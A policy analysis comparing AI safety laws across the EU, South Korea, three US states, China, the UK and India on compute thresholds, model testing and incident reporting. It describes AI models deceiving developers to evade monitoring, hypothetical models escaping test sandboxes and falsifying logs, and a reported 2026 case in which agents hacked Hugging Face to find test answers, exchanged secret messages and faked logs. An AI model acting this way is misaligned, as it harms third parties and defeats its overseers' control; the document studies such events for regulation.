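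### A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose an American company with revenue of $2 billion trains a model with $5\times10^{25}$ operations and offers it in all seven jurisdictions. The company's location makes little difference to which laws apply. The EU act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Crowell & Moring say the three state laws also apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states.

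In the EU, the model's compute is five times the threshold, so the act presumes systemic risk. The company has to notify the Commission and either meet the extra duties or persuade the Commission that they shouldn't apply. In Korea, the model fails the compute condition, so the minister's criteria don't matter. In California, New York and Illinois, the model used half the compute needed to count as a frontier model, so the frontier laws impose no duties on the company for this model, despite the company's revenue. California's and Illinois's laws, unlike New York's, encourage developers to report incidents involving such models. In China, the company's duties depend on the service it offers, not on compute. In the UK, the government's AI Security Institute may test the model if the company agrees.

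If the company continued training with another $6\times10^{25}$ operations of reinforcement learning, the total would reach $1.1\times10^{26}$ and the model would become a frontier model in all three states. The outcome is less clear if a second company does the extra training. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies which companies the law should cover as one of the choices California still faces in implementing it.

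A model above both thresholds brings the laws closer together, but a small developer would separate them again.

| Training compute and developer's revenue | EU | South Korea | The three states, once their laws apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{25}$, $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| $2\times10^{26}$, $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Covered if it meets the other criteria | Covered, with all duties |
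| $2\times10^{26}$, $50 million | Presumed systemic risk | Covered if it meets the other criteria | Covered, with basic duties only |

Researchers could measure how closely two laws agree by comparing the models they cover. Suppose 50 models exceed the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, and five of them also exceed California's threshold of $10^{26}$. If we ignore rebuttals and designations, the Jaccard index (the number of models both laws cover divided by the number either covers) is 5/50, or 0.1. A yes-or-no coding would record the two laws as agreeing because both have a threshold.

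This overlap will probably grow even if no legislature changes its law. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceeded $10^{26}$ operations in 2026, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If 300 models exceeded the lower threshold by 2030 and 200 exceeded the higher one, the index would be 0.67. The two laws would increasingly apply to the same models, but comparing their texts would show no change in either threshold.

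### Averaging the thresholds

Because the thresholds differ by powers of ten, a researcher might compare their base-10 logarithms, which are 25 for the EU and 26 for each of the other four. These have a mean of 25.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The coefficient of variation is therefore 0.016, which looks like almost perfect agreement, but on the original scale it is 0.44.

The coefficient of variation has no clear meaning on a log scale, because it depends on the unit. If the thresholds were written in quintillions ($10^{18}$) of operations, their logarithms would be 7 and 8, and the coefficient would rise to 0.051 even though the thresholds were the same. The standard deviation of the logarithms doesn't depend on the unit. A value of 0.4 means that a typical threshold is about 2.5 times larger or smaller than the average.

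Even the better statistic doesn't capture the thresholds' legal effects. Converted back to operations, the average threshold is $6.3\times10^{25}$, which no law uses. The EU presumes that the model in the example poses systemic risk, while the other four laws leave it out. Because the model is below the average, a researcher might conclude only that a typical law wouldn't cover it, and miss this difference.

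The Commission has the power to amend its threshold. If it chose $10^{26}$, the standard deviation of the five thresholds would fall to zero, which is complete sigma-convergence. But the EU could still designate the model in the example, and its provider could still contest the designation. A Korean system above the threshold would still have to meet the other criteria, and the revenue test would still apply to American developers. The laws would have really converged, but on one parameter. To record this accurately, a codebook would need separate fields for the threshold's value, its legal role and any other way a model can come under the law.

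### Jurisdictions that define models without a number

Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, seventeen define general-purpose AI or a subclass of it. Fifteen of these do so only by describing the model, naming the kind of content it produces, or both. Only the EU and Korea set a numerical threshold.

A company can estimate whether its model exceeds a numerical threshold, but it has to interpret a verbal definition, and these definitions differ a lot. Schwab and colleagues found 52 definitions and checked each for six features, such as large scale and use as a foundation for other systems. The most common feature was training on large amounts of unlabelled data, which appeared in 22 definitions. More than two thirds didn't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what makes a model general-purpose. Eighteen had none of the six features because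 they define generative AI only by its output. Recording only whether a text contains a definition would miss all these differences.

Definitions also differ in whether they describe a model or a system, which is a model plus the components needed to use it. This affects who has to comply, because a duty attached to a model falls on its developer, while a duty attached to a system can fall on a company that builds or uses a product based on someone else's model. Only the EU distinguishes models from systems in binding law. Half of the 52 definitions describe a model, and four describe a system in the EU's sense. Eight use the word "system" but list properties of models.

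### Who tests, and what happens if a model fails

A testing duty involves at least five choices, and two laws can match on one and differ on the rest. The table compares the main testing arrangements for advanced or widely used models.

| | Who tests | What they examine | When | Standard | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (systemic-risk models) | Provider | Systemic risks, including by adversarial testing | Across the model's life | State of the art, with no fixed pass mark | Provider must reduce the risk; regulators can order changes and fine |
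| South Korea ($10^{26}$ and other criteria) | Operator | Risks to safety and users | Across the system's life | Ministry notices and guidelines | Report to the ministry, which can order corrections |
| California and New York | Large developer | Catastrophic risk | Before or at release | Developer's own framework | Whatever the framework requires |
| Illinois | Large developer, plus an independent auditor | Catastrophic risk; the auditor checks compliance | At release; audit every year | Developer's own framework; the auditor uses the act | As above, plus a published audit report |
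| China | Service provider, with official review | Mainly data and content | Before public launch | Technical standard with pass rates | No launch until problems are fixed |
| UK | AI Security Institute | Capabilities and safeguards | When a company gives access | The institute's own methods | No power to require changes |

The EU imposes the most direct duty on developers. Article 55(1)(a) requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and conduct adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave badly. The provider must assess and mitigate the risks it finds. The act doesn't require an outside tester or specify which results are unacceptable, but the Commission's AI Office can investigate and impose fines.

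A voluntary code of practice contains most of the detail. Its safety chapter lists the main risks, including loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also calls for tests of "human uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a user could already do. Providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but Schwab and colleagues note that following it does not create a legal presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards do that, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. The EU's 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to make the code generally valid. The code therefore binds only the companies that have signed it, and counting its provisions as EU law would overstate what the act requires of other companies.

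The American laws let developers choose their own standard. A large developer has to publish a framework that describes how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which thresholds it uses and how it involves third parties. It has to follow the framework and summarise the results when it releases a model. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

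None of these laws sets a level of risk above which a developer may not release a model. They penalise a developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about the risk. A developer with a strict framework could therefore be penalised for conduct that would be lawful under a competitor's looser one. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation in all three states, and $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois.

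The states word the framework duty slightly differently. New York's developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while developers in California and Illinois must describe how they "approach" it. New York's new oversight office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so the state's requirements may change without an amendment to the act.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

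The audit duty starts in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Each year, the developer must hire a third party with relevant technical expertise. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and how good its internal controls are. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

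The audit covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. An auditor could find that a company had fully followed its framework without the auditor testing the model or deciding whether it was safe. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* nevertheless classifies the act under "testing requirement". This is reasonable for a tracker with broad categories, but it would group the Illinois audit, in which an outsider checks a company, with the EU's adversarial testing, in which a company checks its own model.

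California deliberately left annual third-party audits out of SB 53. SB 1047, the bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included them, and the law firm ZwillGen lists them among the stricter requirements that SB 53 omitted. This is a rare case in which the drafting history shows that a state considered a requirement before leaving it out.

Illinois has also made its audit harder to avoid. California and New York allow a developer to comply with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's own. Illinois has a similar clause but accepts a federal rule only if that rule also requires independent audits at least as strict as its own. A coder who recorded all three states as recognising federal rules would miss this condition.

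### China and the UK

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment before launch for services that regulators consider able to shape public opinion or mobilise society. Chee reports that these services must also register with the authorities before the public can use them. A small model in a popular chatbot could therefore need approval, while a much larger model that a company used only internally might not.

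Unlike the EU and American laws, the Chinese system has published pass marks. A 2024 document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, which became the basis for a national standard, requires acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use its tests when they review services. Most of the questions concern illegal, discriminatory or politically prohibited content, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it poses a catastrophic risk as California defines it.

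In the UK, a government body, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models. According to Schwab and colleagues, it examines their capabilities and safeguards and measures human uplift, so its programme is technically similar to parts of the EU code. But the institute has no statutory mandate, tests only the models that companies choose to submit, and can't compel a developer to change one. If a coder compared only the test methods, the UK would look closer to the EU than California does, even though California, unlike the UK, has a binding law.

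### 136 evaluation provisions

The wider survey shows that these differences are typical. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but only six are in binding law. Four of the six require someone to carry out an evaluation, and two of those four, Article 55(1)(a) of the EU act and Article 30 of Korea's, apply to the company that built the model.

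Article 30 is a doubtful case. Schwab and colleagues include it in this count, but their abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. These conflict unless Article 30 falls short of a binding duty. In translation, it says that operators should endeavour to obtain certification before they provide high-impact AI. Cooley similarly describes the act's rule on assessing the effects of high-impact AI on fundamental rights as a duty to "make efforts". A coder could record such a clause as binding because it is in a statute, which would bring the number of binding duties on developers to two, or as weak because an operator can comply by trying, which would leave the number at one.

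Self-assessment is the most common arrangement, appearing in 90 of the 136 provisions. Thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some of these offer a choice between the two. In 43 provisions the duty falls on a company or body that uses AI, and in 40 it falls on a provider, so a count of evaluation duties would mix tests of models with checks by the organisations using them. Another 23 provisions create safety institutes, testing toolkits and similar programmes without requiring anyone to undergo a test.

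Where independent evaluation exists, it often comes from another field of regulation. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates wants banks to commission yearly cybersecurity reviews of outside AI providers, much as they would for other suppliers. Japan uses procurement, requiring companies that sell generative AI to the government to pass its checks. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, classifying rules by their formal legal force makes Japan look more permissive than it is.

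The provisions name sixteen methods, including safety testing, certification and security testing. Safety testing is the most common, appearing in 21 provisions. Human uplift testing appears only twice, in the EU code and the UK institute's approach. Tests of whether people can stop or override a system appear four times, three times in a New South Wales framework for government agencies and once in Indian guidelines. The great majority of provisions name a method but give no benchmark, threshold or result that would count as failure.

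Convergence on testing is hard to assess, even for a careful coder, when laws don't define what counts as a pass. Two laws might both require safety testing, but one regulator might accept a ten-page summary while the other expects months of experiments. Technical standards could later define a pass, perhaps differently in each jurisdiction.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The EU's testing duties for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026. They mainly delay the rules on high-risk systems, which now start to apply in 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An unofficial guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the amendments rolled back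 nothing already in force. The delay therefore doesn't affect the testing duties for the largest models.

The Omnibus also makes the AI Office responsible for pre-market tests of certain high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Schwab and colleagues count this among the six binding evaluation provisions. The duty is binding, but the office has little to test against because the main requirements for high-risk systems don't yet apply. A coder who relied only on the amendment's date would record an active testing duty more than a year too early.

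Korea's act and decree took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). The science ministry has promised at least a year without fines. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials called Korea the first country to set safety duties for frontier AI. The claim is true only because neither the EU nor California is a country. By then, the EU's duties had applied for five months and California's SB 53 since 1 January.

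New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, the duty to publish a safety framework and the audit requirement start a year later. During that year, Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement and publish transparency reports, but not to publish the framework that those reports are supposed to summarise.

The next table compares the seven jurisdictions (21 pairs) using increasingly strict tests. The first four rows include laws that have passed but don't yet apply.

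| Level | Test | Jurisdictions that pass | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Official arrangements for assessing AI models | All seven | 21 |
| Duty | Some companies must assess the risks of their models or services | All except the UK | 15 |
| Parameter | A compute threshold of $10^{26}$ | South Korea, California, New York, Illinois | 6 |
| Parameter and legal role | A foundation model above $10^{26}$ is a frontier model, with no further condition | California, New York, Illinois | 3 |
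| Force | The previous test, for laws already in effect | California | 0 |

Two other tests would also produce no pairs. Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit, and only China has published pass rates.

The last row will change from zero pairs to three on 1 January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect. A chart of that row would show sudden convergence, but all three pairs would be between American states with closely related laws. If the researcher counted the United States as a single jurisdiction, the count would stay at zero.

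## Incident reporting duties compared clause by clause

Although reporting deadlines are numbers, they are hard to compare because each applies only to the events that its own law makes reportable. California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious AI incident, New York will give 72 hours, and India gives six hours for a cyber incident. The same event can require an urgent report under one law and no report under another.

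Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four parts: who receives the report, what event triggers it, how soon it is due and what follows a failure to report. A comparison also needs to cover who has to report and whether the duty covers near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but didn't.

The American rows in the table follow the statutory texts published by AGORA, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly. The maximum EU fine for general-purpose models comes from a forum post, *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*.

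| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
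| EU code of practice | Signatories, to the AI Office | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | None of its own |
| California | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Up to $1 million, large developers only |
| New York (from 2027) | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
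| Illinois (from 2027) | Frontier developers, to the emergency agency and the attorney general | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | As in New York |
| China, generative AI measures | Service providers, to the relevant authorities | Illegal content | Promptly | Penalties under other laws |
| China, cyber-incident measures | Network operators, to cyberspace or sector regulators | Cyber incident above a set severity | 1 to 4 hours | Penalties under other laws |
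| South Korea, financial guidelines | Financial companies, to their supervisor | AI incident that could become systemic | "Immediately" | None |
| India, cyber-incident directions | Companies and public bodies, to the national cyber agency | Listed cyber incidents | 6 hours | Prison or a fine |

The three American laws also require developers to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury within 24 hours, to an authority suited to the incident, such as the police. The laws' penalties apply only to large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue of $50 million must report but faces no stated penalty if it doesn't. The reporting clause therefore passes the four-part test only for large developers.

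Sources differ even on who must report incidents in the EU. Schwab and colleagues record the duties as falling on providers, while *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) also includes deployers of high-risk systems. The difference probably comes from Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires deployers to inform the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. A coder who read only the article on reporting could miss this duty.

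South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, has no channel for reporting serious incidents, but its row may soon change. A draft notification under the Act, which was out for consultation in mid-2026, would create one for operators of high-performance AI above the compute threshold.

### Two definitions of a reportable event

The EU act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, directly or indirectly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights; and serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, a provider has two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten to report a death and 15 to report the rest. The code of practice sets the same deadlines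 for general-purpose models and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. It also asks for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The American definition depends much more on how the harm happened. A "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), changes them or copies them out without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
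2. a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The fourth doesn't require anyone to be hurt. But it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it.

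The next table applies both definitions to five invented events. Each involves a frontier developer that has signed the EU code, and none poses an imminent further danger.

| Event | EU code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's advice contributes to one user's death | 10 days | No duty | No duty |
| A model escapes control and slightly injures someone | No duty | 15 days | 72 hours |
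| A model escapes control and kills someone | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A model permanently disables part of a water network, causing $200 million of damage but no injuries | 2 days | No duty | No duty |
| A model evades monitoring by deceiving its developer, which raises catastrophic risk but harms nobody | No duty | 15 days | 72 hours |

New York is stricter than the EU about deaths in the third event but not in the first, so comparing only their deadlines, 72 hours and ten days, could mislead a researcher. Only one of the five events is reportable everywhere, so the Jaccard index for the EU and California is 1/5, or 0.2. This index depends on which events the researcher invents, but a yes-or-no coding would have shown full agreement.

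The three American states' reporting deadlines are comparable because their triggers have the same wording, but they run from different moments. California counts from "discovering" the incident and doesn't define the word. Illinois counts from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York counts from either that moment "or" a determination that the incident occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026).

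Suppose a developer reasonably believes on 4 March that a reportable incident has occurred and confirms it on 21 March. Its report is due in Illinois on 7 March. In New York it is due the same day, or on 24 March if the developer can choose the later starting point. In California it is due on 19 March if a reasonable belief counts as discovery, and on 5 April if only confirmation does. The California deadline could be 12 or 29 days after the Illinois one.

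Searching for a defined term can also turn up the wrong definition. California's SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, once for reports to the state and once for protecting whistleblowers. The whistleblower definition is broader because it covers any foundation model and counts property damage when someone takes a model's weights.

Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of New York's trigger tied safety incidents to "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than this threshold suggests. It also covered events such as an escape of model weights or a critical failure of controls, even if no harm occurred, provided they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. When New York adopted California's definition, the two states' triggers became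 identical, and many near misses stopped being reportable.

### A model that escapes and hurts nobody

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in revenue sells a frontier model in the EU and India. During one of the company's routine coding tests, the model breaks out of its test environment, uses a stolen password to enter an Indian software firm's server and copies some source code. Engineers stop it after two hours. Nobody is hurt, no service fails and the files contain no personal data.

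In California, the company probably has nothing to report. Its loss of control over the model caused no death or injury, nobody took the model's weights, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The only remaining ground for reporting is deception. If the model falsified its logs to hide the break-in, the company would have to decide whether this demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk and, if so, report it within 15 days. The duty to report therefore depends more on whether the model hid what it was doing than on whether it escaped. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout has clearly met this threshold, and California officials said the same of a real case of this kind, the 2026 Hugging Face incident.

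The EU's answer is less certain. Stolen source code might be serious harm to property, but the other three categories don't seem to fit. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, which would give a signatory of the code five days to report, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added the rules on models. It refers to a malfunctioning "AI system", and a company could argue that a model still being tested isn't one yet.

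India's rule is the simplest to apply. Its list of reportable cyber incidents includes unauthorised access to computer systems, whether or not anyone is harmed. The Indian firm would have six hours from noticing the break-in to report it. It is less clear whether the American developer would also have to report, because the rule is aimed mainly at the victims of attacks. The Indian firm's report might not mention AI, since the firm may not know that a model was responsible.

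The event could lead to a report within six hours in India, a report within five days in the EU and no report in California. Ranking the three laws by their deadlines would give the right order here, but only by coincidence. If the model had stayed inside the company's own network and deceived its monitors, California's law might be the only one of the three to require a report.

### Gaps that California and the EU share

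*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests whether criteria like these catch the incidents they are meant to. Its framework has eight criteria, based on AI law and on older reporting systems in health, finance and nuclear safety. Of the ten incidents tested, five qualified for international escalation, two qualified for an alert, and three required no response. The framework worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harm that builds up from many small cases.

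They identify four weaknesses in current rules, including SB 53 and the EU act:

- Most triggers wait for confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but never learn what the person did next. Only SB 53's clause on deception clearly works without harm.
- The laws assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each might rate as moderate, while the total was severe. EU financial rules already make firms combine IT incidents that have the same root cause.
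- Some triggers are hard to test. A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether it has infringed a fundamental-rights obligation. The American threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is much clearer but leaves out serious events below it.
- The rules assume that an incident has a beginning and an end. Psychological harm from chatbots may affect many people continuously, with no single event to report.

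Gomez and colleagues stress-tested their own framework, but they based their conclusions about the two laws on reading the texts. They mistakenly quote SB 53's trigger for reporting stolen weights as including property damage, which comes from the whistleblower definition. The reporting duty is narrower, so their first criticism is slightly too mild.

Both laws lack these rules, so simple matching would count the gaps as agreement and Jaccard would ignore them. To show that the laws share these gaps, a researcher first has to put the missing rules, such as one for combining related incidents, on the checklist.

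### The 27 provisions in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues applied the four-part test to the twenty jurisdictions in their survey, which excludes the US and China. They found 27 operative provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting, and 78 confirmed absences.

| Feature | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Require or recommend reporting | 27 |
| Apply to the provider of the AI | 9 |
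| State a deadline in hours or days | 6 |
| State both a period and a consequence | 3 |
| Bind a provider and are in force | 3, all from the EU |

Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no incident reporting duty of their own. France and Germany are covered by the EU's, while Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all. Three provisions set both a reporting deadline and a consequence for missing it: Article 73 of the EU AI Act; a 2026 amendment that lets some providers report to the AI Office instead of national authorities; and a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report adverse events involving generative AI, with corrective action if they don't.

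Nineteen provisions state no consequence for failing to report. The other eight apparently include two Indian recommendations that reporting should carry no penalty, which are meant to encourage candour. If so, only six provisions set out an adverse consequence for failing to report: three provide for EU fines, two for corrective orders in Brazil and one for the loss of an Indian platform's legal immunity. Coding provisions only by whether they state a consequence would put fines and recommended leniency in the same category.

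Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty can't be enforced in practice if any of the four parts is missing. This seems too strict for deadlines. They mark Article 55 as incomplete because "without undue delay" isn't a fixed period, but regulators regularly enforce such phrases. EU data protection law uses the same words for telling people about a dangerous leak of their data, and companies can be fined for taking too long. Counting Article 55 would raise the number of complete duties from three to four.

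A part missing from one document may be in another. Two guidelines from India's cyber agency give the six-hour deadline but state no penalty. The agency's 2022 directions, which created the deadline, were issued under a statute that provides for up to a year in prison or a fine. Together, the documents contain all four parts.

Eight of the 27 provisions use a reporting channel built for something else, such as cyber incidents or money laundering. This is a sensible shortcut because regulators already have powers over the companies involved. But these provisions usually keep the channel's original reporting trigger, so an AI failure that leaks no data and interrupts no service may never be reported.

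Whether the survey counts a reporting duty from another area of law, such as cybersecurity, can depend on a passing mention of AI. India's cyber duty is in the survey because the guidelines name AI-assisted attacks. Switzerland has no reporting provision in the survey, although operators of its critical infrastructure have had to report cyberattacks within 24 hours since April 2025. If a Swiss agency published guidance saying that this duty covers attacks by AI agents, the survey might record a new provision even though nobody's duties had changed.

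### The OECD definition as a coding test

Schwab and colleagues used a single definition of a serious incident, the OECD's, for all twenty jurisdictions in the survey. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A serious incident is a more severe incident of this kind. An event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't, such as a near miss, is a "hazard".

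The same definition underlies the OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025 as a benchmark for different countries and sectors. The framework is a template with 29 items of information, such as the date, the type of harm and the AI system involved, seven of which are mandatory for anyone who uses it. It could make reports from different countries much easier to combine, but it doesn't require anyone to file a report, and it sets no deadline or penalty. The reporting duties of two countries that adopted the template could still differ in all four parts.

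Using this definition as a coding test favours the EU, whose definition of a serious incident has almost the same four categories of harm. It also excludes any duty that applies only to near misses. By contrast, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores them as a separate item.

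Leaving out near misses can raise or lower measured agreement. If country A requires reports of injuries and near misses, and country B requires reports of injuries only, the OECD test records the same duty in both. Scoring near misses separately gives a Jaccard index of 1/2. But if countries C and D both require reports of near misses only, the OECD test records no duty in either, so the results omit their agreement.

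No instrument in Schwab and colleagues' survey imposes a binding duty to report a near miss, but two non-binding ones come close. The EU code defines near misses, but the provider judges whether one seriously undermines its safety case, and may update a safety document instead of filing an incident report. South Korea's financial guidelines are stricter on this point, because a company should report as soon as it is concerned that an incident may occur. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that the EU and the American states make near misses reportable, including those during training and testing.

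If they do, a study that uses the OECD test will record no change, since these jurisdictions already pass it. It would also have missed New York's change in the other direction. The June 2025 version and the final law would get the same code because both require reports of serious harm, although only the June version covered an escape of model weights that had not yet hurt anyone.

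## Whether similar texts produce similar practice

The text of a reporting duty doesn't show how many people the regulator employs to read the reports, whether it has ever fined anyone, how a court would interpret a word like "serious", or what companies actually do. Practice can therefore differ between jurisdictions with identical laws and be much the same between those with different laws.

Officials decide much of how a law works in practice after it passes. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists choices that California still faces under SB 53, such as how detailed developers' safety frameworks should be and how to triage incident reports. New York and Illinois will make their own choices under laws with very similar wording.

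Practice also depends on budgets. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from frontier developers, fine them and evaluate their models. The unit responsible had 36 people when these powers took effect in August 2026, according to The Next Web. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026) reports that the Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

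### Where evidence of practice comes from

Researchers can interview companies and officials, read enforcement records, study company documents, or compare how several legal systems handle the same event. Interviews can reveal informal pressure that nobody writes down, but the answers depend on who agrees to talk.

Enforcement records are stronger evidence, but an empty record is hard to interpret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. If a state receives no incident reports, there may have been no reportable incidents, or companies may have ignored the law.

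Company documents let outsiders compare promises with conduct. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had released a model without the safeguards its own framework required, which would breach SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this. But published documents can leave out a lot. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). On those figures, a researcher who relied on public disclosures would have missed about two thirds of the incidents.

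### The Hugging Face incident

One incident in July 2026 came before regulators on both sides of the Atlantic. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how it happened during an OpenAI test of how well two of its models could hack. Researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to an environment without internet access. Agents running on the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

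About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

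That is a reasonable reading of the law, but not the only one. The hack caused none of the harms that trigger a report, so only the law's clause on models that deceive their developers could have required one. Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that it was unclear whether the incident met any element of that clause. They noted that the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

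In late August, two weeks after the official gave his view, an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supplied some of that evidence. It found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The case for deception is now much stronger, but the clause also requires that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, which remains hard to show. The emergency office has since told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which doesn't answer the question about deception.

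In the EU, OpenAI informed the Commission before the incident became public. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published by Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the incident was reportable under the act but that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that other lawyers dispute whether the act applies at all. Commission officials said they were informed "bilaterally" and might follow up more formally. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI was filing a report under Article 55, the act's reporting duty for the largest models, or only briefing the regulator.

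The authorities' later actions weren't what one would expect from comparing reporting duties. The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August, its first regulatory move under the act, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). California, where officials had found no duty to report, went further. Its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in November.

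In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General sues under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The Attorney General argues that the Hugging Face hack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

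If the court agrees with the attorney general, developers in California could in effect have a duty to contain their models during testing, without any change to an AI statute. A corpus of AI laws would not include that duty, or explain why Pennsylvania, which isn't one of the three states with a frontier AI law, joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

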